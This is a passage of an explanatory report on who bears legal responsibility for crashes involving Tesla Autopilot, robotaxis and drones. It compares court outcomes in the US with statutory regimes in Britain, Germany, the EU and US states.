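In late December 2019, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot left a freeway at 74 mph and ran a red light in Gardena, near Los Angeles. It hit a Honda Civic and killed both people inside, Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez. Prosecutors charged the Tesla's driver, Kevin Aziz Riad, with two counts of vehicular manslaughter. Krisher and Dazio (2022) reported that he was apparently the first American to face a felony charge over a fatal crash in a partly automated car.

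The driver first pleaded not guilty, then no contest, which meant accepting the conviction without admitting guilt. He could have gone to prison for more than seven years but got two years of probation, with 90 days of house arrest, 100 hours of community service and 31 days of work service, according to CarAdvice's *US driver in Tesla ‘Autopilot’ crash which killed two motorists avoids jail*. In December 2023, on the day Tesla's Autopilot recall became public, a court also ordered him to pay just over $23,000 in restitution, according to Fortune's *Tesla driver who killed 2 people while using autopilot must pay $23,000* (2023).

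Donald Slavik, a lawyer for Alcazar Lopez's family, told Fortune that the crash would probably not have happened if the recall's remedy had limited Autopilot to controlled-access highways. That seems right, because the red light was on a local street. But because of the plea, no criminal court had to examine why Autopilot would work there, or what Aziz Riad had expected it to do.

Claims Journal's *As Criminal Case Against Tesla Driver Wraps Up, Questions About Autopilot Endure* (2023) reports that experts saw the charges as a warning to drivers not to rely on systems like Autopilot. One victim's spouse blamed both the driver, Aziz Riad, and Tesla, and thought probation too lenient. The victims' families had sued both, and Tesla settled over the Gardena deaths in September 2025, according to FreightWaves' *Tesla settles two California Autopilot suits after recent Florida loss*.

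### The Key Largo crash

Much more is public about the Florida case, *Benavides v. Tesla*, because it went to trial. The main facts are in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), in which Judge Beth Bloom decided which claims a jury should hear.

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was a few miles from home in Key Largo, driving a Model S on Autopilot along an unlit two-lane road. On such roads the cruise control limited the car to 45 mph, but McGee was pressing the accelerator and doing 62. Pressing the accelerator left the automatic steering on. About a minute before the crash, the dashboard displayed a message that the cruise control would not brake.

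He then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car's sensors detected a stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but the car did not sound an alarm or brake. It went through the junction and hit the Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and Angulo was seriously injured.

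McGee told police that he had looked down for his phone. He later agreed that watching the road had been his job and that nothing had prevented him from avoiding the crash. He had also believed that Autopilot would stop the car for a parked vehicle.

Autopilot had locked McGee out for inattention 23 times in the three months he had owned the car. He often restored access by pulling over and shifting into park, then back into drive. On the day of the crash, he had already been locked out once and was one warning away from a second lockout. Tesla's records showed the misuse, but the company had not significantly restricted his use of the system.

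### What the jury had to decide

Benavides's family and Angulo argued that the car lacked three safeguards: location limits (geofencing) to keep Autopilot off roads it was not designed for, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the car's lane. They said Tesla had known about misuse for years, because the NTSB had recommended location limits after the fatal 2016 crash.

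Tesla blamed McGee alone. In a motion filed after the trial, Tesla (2025) argued that no car in 2019 could have prevented the crash, because McGee was pressing the accelerator. It said that the car met or exceeded industry standards and that McGee neither read nor followed its repeated warnings.

The braking claim was the weakest of the three. One of the plaintiffs' own experts, Alan Moore, had not firmly concluded that the emergency brakes should have come on. Tesla's point about other cars in 2019 also answers this claim much better than the other two. General Motors had sold a system with a driver-facing camera and a restriction to mapped highways since 2017, so both were practical by then, even if most carmakers had not adopted them.

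It was harder to prove that either would have saved Benavides. The plaintiffs' other main expert, the engineering professor and robotaxi critic Missy Cummings, conceded that it would be speculative to say McGee would have left his phone alone if he had been driving without Autopilot. Drivers without Autopilot run the same stop sign. But a driver who has to steer has a strong reason not to rummage on the floor at 62 mph, and the car was steering for McGee.

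Before the trial, Bloom dismissed two other claims. She rejected the manufacturing defect claim because nothing suggested that McGee's car differed from Tesla's design, and the negligent misrepresentation claim because the victims themselves had not relied on anything Tesla said. She let the jury consider design defect, failure to warn and punitive damages.

### From $129 million to $243 million

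On 1 August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. It valued the losses of Benavides's mother at $35 million, her father's at $24 million and Angulo's at $70 million, according to Exlitem. Tesla's bill follows from those figures:

- **Total compensation:** $35 million + $24 million + $70 million = $129 million
- **Tesla's share:** 33% of $129 million = $42.57 million
- **With punitive damages:** $42.57 million + $200 million = $242.57 million

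McGee's share was the other $86 million or so of compensation. He had settled with the plaintiffs before the trial, according to The Daily Record's *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash* (2026), and few drivers could pay that much. When fault is shared, victims may never receive the compensation that a jury assigns to a driver, so their lawyers have good reason to argue that the jury should assign a high percentage of fault to the manufacturer.

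More than four-fifths of the damages Tesla owes are punitive, and its 33% share of fault does not reduce that part. Jurors could think McGee did more to cause the crash and still think Tesla's own conduct deserved punishment. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) suggests that blaming the driver may no longer work for Tesla with juries. It had worked before, but this was also the first such case in which the victim was a third party, according to the school's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. A bystander never agreed to supervise the car, so jurors had no reason to blame the plaintiffs.

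### The appeal

In February 2026, Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. In *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, Curley (2026) reports for the legal news service Law360 Tesla's argument that McGee's recklessness, not a defect, caused the crash. The plaintiffs reply, according to Curley, that the jury heard enough evidence to conclude that McGee was misled about Autopilot and that defects led to the crash.

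In its motion to Bloom, Tesla had also objected to what jurors heard about Elon Musk's predictions, other accidents and Tesla's handling of the crash data. The objection about Musk has some merit, since McGee testified that Musk's statements did not affect his decision to buy the car. But McGee also said he had probably watched online videos about the car's features, including one that showed people driving without using their hands.

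The Chamber of Commerce and three other business groups warn that the verdict will discourage innovation. They argue that a company may add no safety features if adding one makes it liable for leaving out others. They also point out that extra features can create risks. For example, a car that brakes for objects outside its lane will sometimes brake unnecessarily, and the car behind may hit it.

That objection is fair for the braking claim but less so for the others. Checking whether a driver is awake and watching does not make a car stop suddenly. The threat of liability could also encourage companies to add such checks, particularly when their own data show that a driver has been locked out repeatedly.

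The punitive award is more vulnerable than the finding of fault. In February 2025 a Florida appeals court ruled out punitive damages in *Tesla v. Banner*, another case over a fatal Autopilot crash in 2019. It called Autopilot "state-of-the-art" and found no sign that Tesla knew, or should have known, that the features were likely to kill or seriously injure someone. Tesla says the evidence in the two cases was essentially the same, so a federal court applying Florida law must reach the same result. Bloom had concluded before the trial that jurors could reasonably find recklessness, because Tesla could have restricted where Autopilot worked and had ignored advice to do so. Tesla replies that much of the evidence she relied on was discredited at trial.

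Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla should not be punished when the jury held the driver primarily responsible. But punitive damages depend on how badly the company itself behaved, not on its share of responsibility for the crash.

Tesla also disputes the size of the award. It told Bloom that Florida law caps punitive damages at three times the compensation, and that constitutional due process limits them further, to no more than the compensation itself. Tesla calculates both limits from its own share of the compensation, $42.57 million. If the cap of three times were calculated from the full $129 million, it would be $387 million and would not reduce the award.

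| Possible outcome for Tesla | Amount owed |
|---|---|
| Verdict stands in full | $242.6 million |
| Punitive damages of three times Tesla's share | $170.3 million |
| Punitive damages equal to Tesla's share | $85.1 million |
| No punitive damages | $42.6 million |
| No liability | Nothing |

The court could also order a new trial or reduce the compensation, which Tesla calls excessive because it exceeded what the plaintiffs had asked for. Tesla turned down an offer to settle for $60 million before the trial, according to Fortune (2025). It will end up paying less than that only if the appeal removes nearly all of the punitive damages or clears the company.

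Tesla made its latest filing in November 2026. As of early December, the Eleventh Circuit does not appear to have ruled.

### Why the outcomes differed

A criminal court ordered $23,000 in restitution for two deaths in Gardena, while a civil jury awarded $243 million for one death and one serious injury in Key Largo. The difference reflects the type of case more than how careless each driver was. Restitution in a criminal case mostly covers expenses such as funerals, and a court can order it only from the person convicted. A civil jury can also award damages for grief and pain, and can add punitive damages large enough to matter to a big company.

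The outcome therefore depended largely on which court heard the case. Criminal courts looked mainly at what Vasquez and Aziz Riad had done at the wheel. The Florida jury also considered decisions Tesla had made years earlier about where Autopilot would work and what would happen to drivers who kept ignoring warnings. If the Gardena families' suit had reached a jury, Tesla might have faced a similar verdict.

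In experiments, people blame the human more than the machine when both make a mistake, and the Florida jury did too. But the jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which does not fit Awad and colleagues' worry that juries would be lenient toward manufacturers. One jury is weak evidence either way, especially since Tesla won two Autopilot trials in California in 2023, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Another Fatal Crash Lawsuit Ahead of Jury Trial* (2025).

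### What settlements hide

Fortune reports that many similar cases against Tesla ended in dismissal or a settlement before trial. Within weeks of the Florida verdict, Tesla settled two California suits on confidential terms (Carrier Management, 2025). One was over the Gardena crash, and the other was over a teenager who died in 2019 when a Model 3 on Autopilot crashed. In 2026 Tesla settled another suit, over a fatal 2023 crash into a stationary emergency vehicle (OECD, *Tesla Settles Fatal Autopilot Crash Lawsuit in California*, 2026).

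When a settlement is confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether the company paid a large sum because its case was weak or a small one to save on legal fees. The settlement also does not divide fault by percentage, and the public may never see the evidence that a trial would have brought out. For example, McGee's 23 lockouts are useful to anyone studying driver monitoring, but most people would not know about them if Tesla had accepted the $60 million offer.

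Settlements also make the trial record unrepresentative. A company that settles the cases it expects to lose will win most of those that go to trial, whatever the quality of its cars. Tesla's two wins and one large loss are too few, and too skewed by settlements, to show how often juries would hold it responsible.

Families can still have good reasons to settle. Benavides died in 2019, and more than seven years later her parents are still waiting to learn how much of the award the courts will uphold.

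### When there is no driver to blame

No American jury appears to have divided fault over a crash in which a car had nobody at the wheel. The most serious case so far ended in a settlement, with Cruise, a General Motors company, reportedly paying the victim between $8 million and $12 million. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi while she was on foot. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over while she was underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

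Cruise had no supervisor on board to blame, but another driver had started the accident and fled. A robotaxi company can still argue that the fault is shared by other motorists, or by a pedestrian who steps out unexpectedly, as Herzberg did in Tempe. It would find it much harder to blame a remote assistant who gave bad advice, because an employer is usually liable for its employees' mistakes.

In November 2024, Cruise admitted giving federal regulators a false report that left out the dragging, and agreed to pay a criminal fine of $500,000 for doing so.

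## How statutes assign responsibility in advance

The Florida jury divided the blame for the Key Largo crash six years after it happened. A statute can partly settle blame in advance by naming who is responsible for an automated vehicle. Britain and Germany have done this in detail, while American states have done less.

An invented crash makes the differences easier to see. A car that is driving itself reaches roadworks it can't interpret and requests help. The human responds late or wrongly, and the car hits a pedestrian and breaks her leg. The human may be in the driver's seat or may be a remote assistant in an office. These are the likely outcomes, with the British rules as they will stand once they are fully in force:

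| Place and human | Who could face prosecution | Who pays the pedestrian | Who can recover the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, person in the driver's seat | That person, but generally only once the time for taking over has run out | The car's insurer | The insurer, from anyone else who was liable |
| Britain, remote assistant | Probably nobody for the driving itself, though the government can fine the companies | The car's insurer | The insurer, from anyone else who was liable |
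| Germany, remote assistant | The assistant, if careless | The car's keeper, through its insurer | The insurer, from the manufacturer if the car was defective |
| Texas or California, remote assistant | Probably nobody | The company, after a claim or lawsuit | The company, from others at fault, under state law or a contract |

### The British driver's immunity

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* creates a legal role called the "user-in-charge", someone who sits where they could take control of a car while an authorised system drives it. Mondaq's *Robotaxis, ADAS And The Regulatory Framework For Self-driving Vehicles In Great Britain* likens the role to that of a Level 3 driver.

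Part 2 of the Act, *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), protects users-in-charge from prosecution for the way the car drives. If the car speeds or runs a red light, they commit no offence. When a user-in-charge has to take over, the car issues a "transition demand", which gives them a set time to take control. The government must require the car to keep driving safely during that time, give a further alert when it ends, and respond safely if nobody has taken over.

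Suppose the car allows ten seconds to take over, an illustrative figure because the Act does not set one. If the car hits the pedestrian after eight seconds, the user-in-charge is immune, even if they were reading. If it hits her after twelve seconds, they can normally be prosecuted as the driver. But they keep their immunity if the crash happened because the car did not respond safely when they failed to take over, for example because it carried on at full speed.

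The Act also covers a driver who takes over at the last moment. They are not guilty if the crash results from something the car did earlier and they drove as well as one could reasonably expect of a careful and competent driver "in the circumstances". Given how long steering took to settle in the Leeds simulator study, a court could reasonably read those last words as allowing for some clumsy steering. It could also decide that a careful driver would have braked.

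Users-in-charge who rely on the immunity must prove that they had that role and that the time for taking over had not run out. If they argue instead that the car failed to cope safely, they need only produce enough evidence to raise the point, and prosecutors must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. Either way, the car's records will be crucial. Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists access to this data among the main unresolved issues for insurers, who need to know whether the car or the human was in control. The Act lets the government require companies to collect the data and share it with insurers.

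The immunity does not cover being drunk or unlicensed, or tampering with the car so that the system works where it shouldn't.

It also does not protect drivers of partly automated cars. The government can authorise a car only if it can travel safely without anyone monitoring it, ready to intervene immediately. A Level 2 car needs that monitoring, so its driver remains legally responsible throughout. These drivers are also the most likely to get no warning before they have to act.

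From 7 January 2027, companies may use words such as "self-driving", "driverless" and "autonomous" to market a vehicle to the British public only if the government has authorised or listed it as able to drive itself. The Department for Transport's *Protecting marketing terms for automated vehicles* (2026) explains that misleading marketing can make drivers think they needn't watch the road. The maximum penalty is two years in prison. On a plain reading, Tesla could not advertise its supervised system there as "Full Self-Driving". A separate offence covers any marketing likely to mislead people in the same way, even if it avoids the restricted words. Better names should help drivers who misunderstand the system, but not those who knowingly misuse it.

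### British companies and their remote staff

When nobody on board is responsible for driving, the Act assigns responsibility to two kinds of company. An "authorised self-driving entity" has general responsibility for making sure the car continues to drive safely and legally. A licensed operator has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during a journey.

If the operator's remote assistant wrongly tells the car that the way is clear, and the car then does something that would be an offence for a human driver, the car has committed a "traffic infraction". The government can order the authorised company to prevent a repeat, compensate road users or pay a penalty. The company is exempt only if the operator's breach of its licensing requirements "wholly" caused the infraction.

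That word makes it hard for the authorised company to blame the assistant. If the company's software could have rejected the bad answer, or if the company designed a confusing question, the assistant's mistake was not the whole cause. The government can separately penalise the operator for breaching its own requirements, so both companies could face penalties in a case like the Austin school bus.

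The legal position of a remote assistant, who answers questions from an office, is less clear. The user-in-charge's immunity covers only people inside the vehicle, but the assistant is probably not driving, so ordinary driving offences don't fit well either.

The Act's toughest penalties for these companies concern what they tell the government. A company commits an offence if it gives false or misleading information relevant to safety, or fails to provide safety information when required. If the missing information would have revealed a heightened risk of a certain kind of incident, and an incident of that kind then kills or seriously injures someone, the maximum sentence is 14 years. Senior managers who agreed to the original offence are guilty too.

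Any employee the company has nominated as responsible for the information is also liable, unless they took all reasonable precautions. That employee could become a moral crumple zone, blamed for decisions made above them. But they are better placed than a safety driver, because the rules must require their consent to the nomination and they have more time to check a report than a driver has to react.

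It is also an offence to use a vehicle on the road with nobody in a position to control it, unless an authorised system is driving and a licensed operator is overseeing the journey. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment if the vehicle kills someone.

### Who pays in Britain

The rules on compensation are older and have been in force since 2021. *Automated vehicles* (2022), the first part of the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, makes the insurer pay when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself. An injured pedestrian has to prove only that the car partly caused the accident, not that it was defective or that anyone was careless.

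Suppose her losses come to £100,000 and she was 10% to blame for stepping out. The insurer owes her £90,000, and she doesn't have to wait for it to settle who else is liable. The insurer can then claim from anyone else who would have been liable to her, such as a manufacturer that sold a defective car or an operator whose assistant was negligent.

In Florida, by contrast, the jury assigned two-thirds of the compensation to George McGee, the driver, and Tesla does not have to pay his share. The British approach would have spared the victims from having to seek that share from him, but only if the car had qualified as driving itself, and McGee's did not because he was supposed to be monitoring it. After a crash like his, a British victim would normally claim against the driver and the driver's ordinary motor insurance.

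Insurers can refuse to cover an owner's injuries if the owner made prohibited changes to the software or failed to install an update they knew, or should have known, was critical to safety. The insurer must still pay an injured pedestrian, but can then recover the money from the owner as far as the policy allows. A person in charge of the car gets nothing if the accident was caused entirely by their carelessness in letting the car drive itself when it was not appropriate.

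### When the British rules take effect

The immunity does not protect anyone yet, because the government cannot authorise a car until its statement of safety principles takes effect, and Parliament has to approve the statement first. Consultation on a draft closed in September 2026. According to *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, from the industry body techUK, another consultation on the wider framework should follow around the turn of the year. In June 2025 the Department for Transport expected the full Act to be in effect from the second half of 2027. That still looks possible, but much detailed regulation has to come first.

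The draft would require a car to drive as safely as a careful and competent human. techUK calls this materially higher than the standard of the average driver and is glad that the draft avoids numerical targets. Without numbers, it will be harder to tell whether a company has met the standard. Many passengers may also want cars to be safer than that, as Cox's survey of Americans suggested.

Passenger services can start sooner. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) reports that rules allowing the government to issue permits for them came into force on 15 May 2026. In London the government also needs Transport for London's consent. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) argues that Transport for London should control the permits itself, as it does for taxis. In October the committee wrote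 that nobody had launched a fully autonomous passenger service in Europe, though several companies were testing in London. It had also heard no convincing plan for protecting passengers from assault or helping them in a medical emergency.

### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to allow driverless vehicles in approved areas. Unlike Britain, Germany gives legal duties to an individual. Each vehicle must have a "technical supervisor" who can remotely switch off the driving system or approve manoeuvres.

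The supervisor does not have to watch the vehicle continuously. When the vehicle can't continue without breaking a traffic rule, it proposes a manoeuvre and sends the data needed to judge it. The supervisor assesses the proposal and decides whether to approve it. The supervisor must also respond to warnings about the vehicle's condition and contact the passengers if the vehicle has brought itself to a safe stop.

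In the roadworks example, a late answer from the supervisor should not cause a crash, because the vehicle must be able to put itself into a safe state without help. A wrong answer should not cause one either, because the vehicle must check any manoeuvre the supervisor orders and refuse it if it would endanger anyone. If the vehicle hits the pedestrian anyway, both the supervisor and the software have probably failed.

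The supervisor could then face prosecution under Germany's ordinary law against negligently causing injury. Prosecutors would have to show carelessness, which might be difficult if the picture was poor or the supervisor had little time. They would at least know whom to investigate, but this clarity also creates the risk Elish describes, since the supervisor may have had little influence over how the vehicle presented the choice.

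The pedestrian's compensation doesn't depend on any of this, because the vehicle's keeper, usually the company that runs it, is liable whether or not anyone was careless. The limit for deaths and injuries in one accident is €10 million, twice the limit for conventional cars. The keeper's compulsory insurance must also cover the technical supervisor, so a mistake at work should not ruin the supervisor financially, though it could still leave them with a criminal record.

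### The EU's new product liability rules

A pedestrian in Germany or any other EU country may also be able to claim from the manufacturer. The new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive continues to govern older ones. Robotaxi fleets may therefore contain identical-looking cars under different rules for years. A major software update could bring an older car under the new directive, which can treat a substantially modified product as a new one.

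The directive explicitly counts software as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A manufacturer can also be liable for a defect that arose after the sale if it still controlled the software, including when it failed to supply an update needed for safety.

A pedestrian would find it very hard to prove a defect in driving software without the company's data. A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. If the technology's complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the injury, once the claimant shows that this is likely. These rules could make a difference because important details have been redacted from some American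 crash reports.

The directive also bars a manufacturer from paying the pedestrian less because someone else, such as a supervisor, contributed to the crash. If a defect and a supervisor's late response together caused €100,000 of harm, she can claim the full amount from the manufacturer, which can then try to recover some of it from the supervisor or their employer. Under Florida's rules, a manufacturer with 33% of the fault would normally owe her only €33,000.

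### American state laws and federal bills

The US federal government sets safety standards for vehicles, while states license drivers and decide most questions of liability. Meeting a federal standard does not protect a manufacturer from being sued.

States differ on who counts as the driver. A 2017 Texas law made the owner of an automated driving system its legal operator under traffic rules, even when the owner is not in the car. Under this law, the company, rather than the remote agent, would be responsible for a traffic violation like the one in Austin. The law did not settle who should compensate an injured child.

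In California, police long had no practical way to ticket a car with nobody in it. Since July 2026, state law has allowed them to send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance instead. The Department of Motor Vehicles also receives the notice and can restrict or suspend the company's permit, and losing access to freeways would harm a large company far more than a traffic fine.

California's 2018 rules for driverless testing described a remote operator as someone who monitors the car, and required that person to have training and the right class of driving licence. That description now looks dated, and it does not fit Waymo's agents. In 2025 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles proposed separate requirements for remote drivers and remote assistants, which fits how companies work much better. The state's new hotline rule addresses the delays that first responders faced in the San Francisco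 power cut, but answering fire crews quickly does not ensure that remote staff will also respond quickly to a stuck car.

None of these rules guarantees the pedestrian a quick payment, because she would have to negotiate or sue. In California, each party at fault can be liable for all of her economic losses, such as medical bills, but only for its own share of the compensation for pain and suffering. The company would normally also be liable for the assistant's negligence, though that may be less simple if the assistant works for a contractor abroad.

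Congress has tried to write national rules since 2017, when the House passed the SELF DRIVE Act but the Senate did not. House Republicans introduced a new version in early 2026 that would require companies to prepare a "safety case", a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a vehicle is safe. No such bill appears to have become law by early December 2026. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress meets in January will lapse, and the Democrats, who will then control both houses, may prefer a different one.

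### The EU AI Act and automation bias

All of these laws determine who is responsible for a supervisor's mistake. The EU's AI Act is also meant to prevent mistakes caused by automation bias. Article 14 requires companies that develop high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively and "remain aware" of this bias.

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) believe the Act is the first EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly. Automation bias is the only cognitive bias in the Act, and they found little explanation of why lawmakers chose it.

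Their main criticism is that the Act explicitly makes the developer responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias, although over-reliance also depends on workload, training and time pressure, which the organisation using the system controls. A developer might treat a warning in the manual as enough to meet the duty. The user would then have to resist a bias that the screen, or the number of cases per hour, encourages.

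Skitka's experiments support their concern, because explaining the errors to students in advance reduced only commission errors. Even a well-informed remote assistant would need enough time and a clear question.

A defender of the Act could reply that Article 14 requires more than awareness. Oversight must be effective, and the organisation using the system must assign people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Laux and Ruschemeier themselves use that wording to argue that both companies should adopt measures that demonstrably reduce bias. They suggest that the Act's supporting technical standards should refer to current research. But pushing developers only to prevent over-reliance could encourage them to design systems that people overrule too often.

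The duty would be hard to enforce because awareness is a state of mind, and a single mistake rarely proves automation bias. A tired or badly trained person might have made the same mistake anyway. Laux and Ruschemeier think courts would have to depend on experts, who could check timestamps for signs that overseers were not paying attention. They also point out that nobody may know the right answer in a case such as a disputed hiring decision. That is less of a problem for vehicles, since video can usually show whether a school bus had its lights flashing.

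The AI Act exempts cars covered by the EU's vehicle approval laws, and drones covered by its aviation law, from most of its direct requirements, including the human oversight requirements in Article 14. Instead, the European Commission must take those oversight requirements into account when it writes new technical rules under the vehicle and aviation laws. A robotaxi company that fails to train its staff about automation bias therefore doesn't necessarily violate Article 14. The Act can apply directly to AI that manages road traffic, such as a safety component in a signal control system.

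### From the drone pilot to the company

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposes to shift responsibility for drone flights beyond the pilot's sight from individual pilots to companies. Under the existing rules for small drones, Part 107, a licensed remote pilot is directly responsible for each flight, and companies need case-by-case permission to fly beyond the pilot's sight. The proposed Part 108 would make such flights routine. The company would hold the permit or certificate and answer to the FAA for the whole operation.

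Two human roles would remain. An operations supervisor would have overall charge of the company's flights, and flight coordinators would oversee the drones and intervene if necessary. Neither would need an FAA pilot's licence, because the drones would largely fly themselves.

Suppose a drone drifts off course, its flight coordinator responds late, and the drone hits someone. The FAA would mainly target the company, which chose the software, the staffing and the number of drones per person. That fits the limited control Wing's pilots have. The injured person would still have to seek compensation under state law.

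Under this change, a coordinator without a pilot's licence may find it harder to tell an employer to stop. A licensed pilot has professional standing, and a personal reason to refuse an unsafe flight, because the FAA could take the licence away. But the pilot responsible for the flight at the Orlando drone show still launched with the flight area in the wrong place.

The proposal would also shift some responsibility to pilots of crewed aircraft. At present, drones must give way. Ray (2026), in *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule*, explains that Part 108 would generally give drones priority over crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position, except near airports, in busy controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. Wing's pilots in the Oregon State experiment found crewed aircraft through those broadcasts, so an aircraft that doesn't broadcast might not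 appear on a display like theirs. The rule would make that aircraft's pilot responsible for avoiding a collision, even though a small drone is very hard to see from a cockpit. Many commenters objected to making crewed aircraft yield or warned that the varying rules would cause confusion.

AVweb reported on 3 December 2026 that the FAA had still not issued the final rule, four days before its legal deadline. A White House office had been reviewing the text since 10 July. The text may not change much, since Pete Meachum, chief of staff at the Department of Transportation, said that what the public had already seen was "very much what's coming", according to FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*. He said the delay was partly to avoid tying companies to technology that could soon be out of date.

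The EU already puts much of the responsibility on the company operating the drone. For riskier flights, such as those beyond the pilot's sight, the operator generally assesses the risks and gets authorisation from a national aviation authority. It must then name a remote pilot for each flight. If no pilot can intervene during the flight, the operator has to assign the pilot's tasks to people or systems and make sure each task is covered from take-off to landing.
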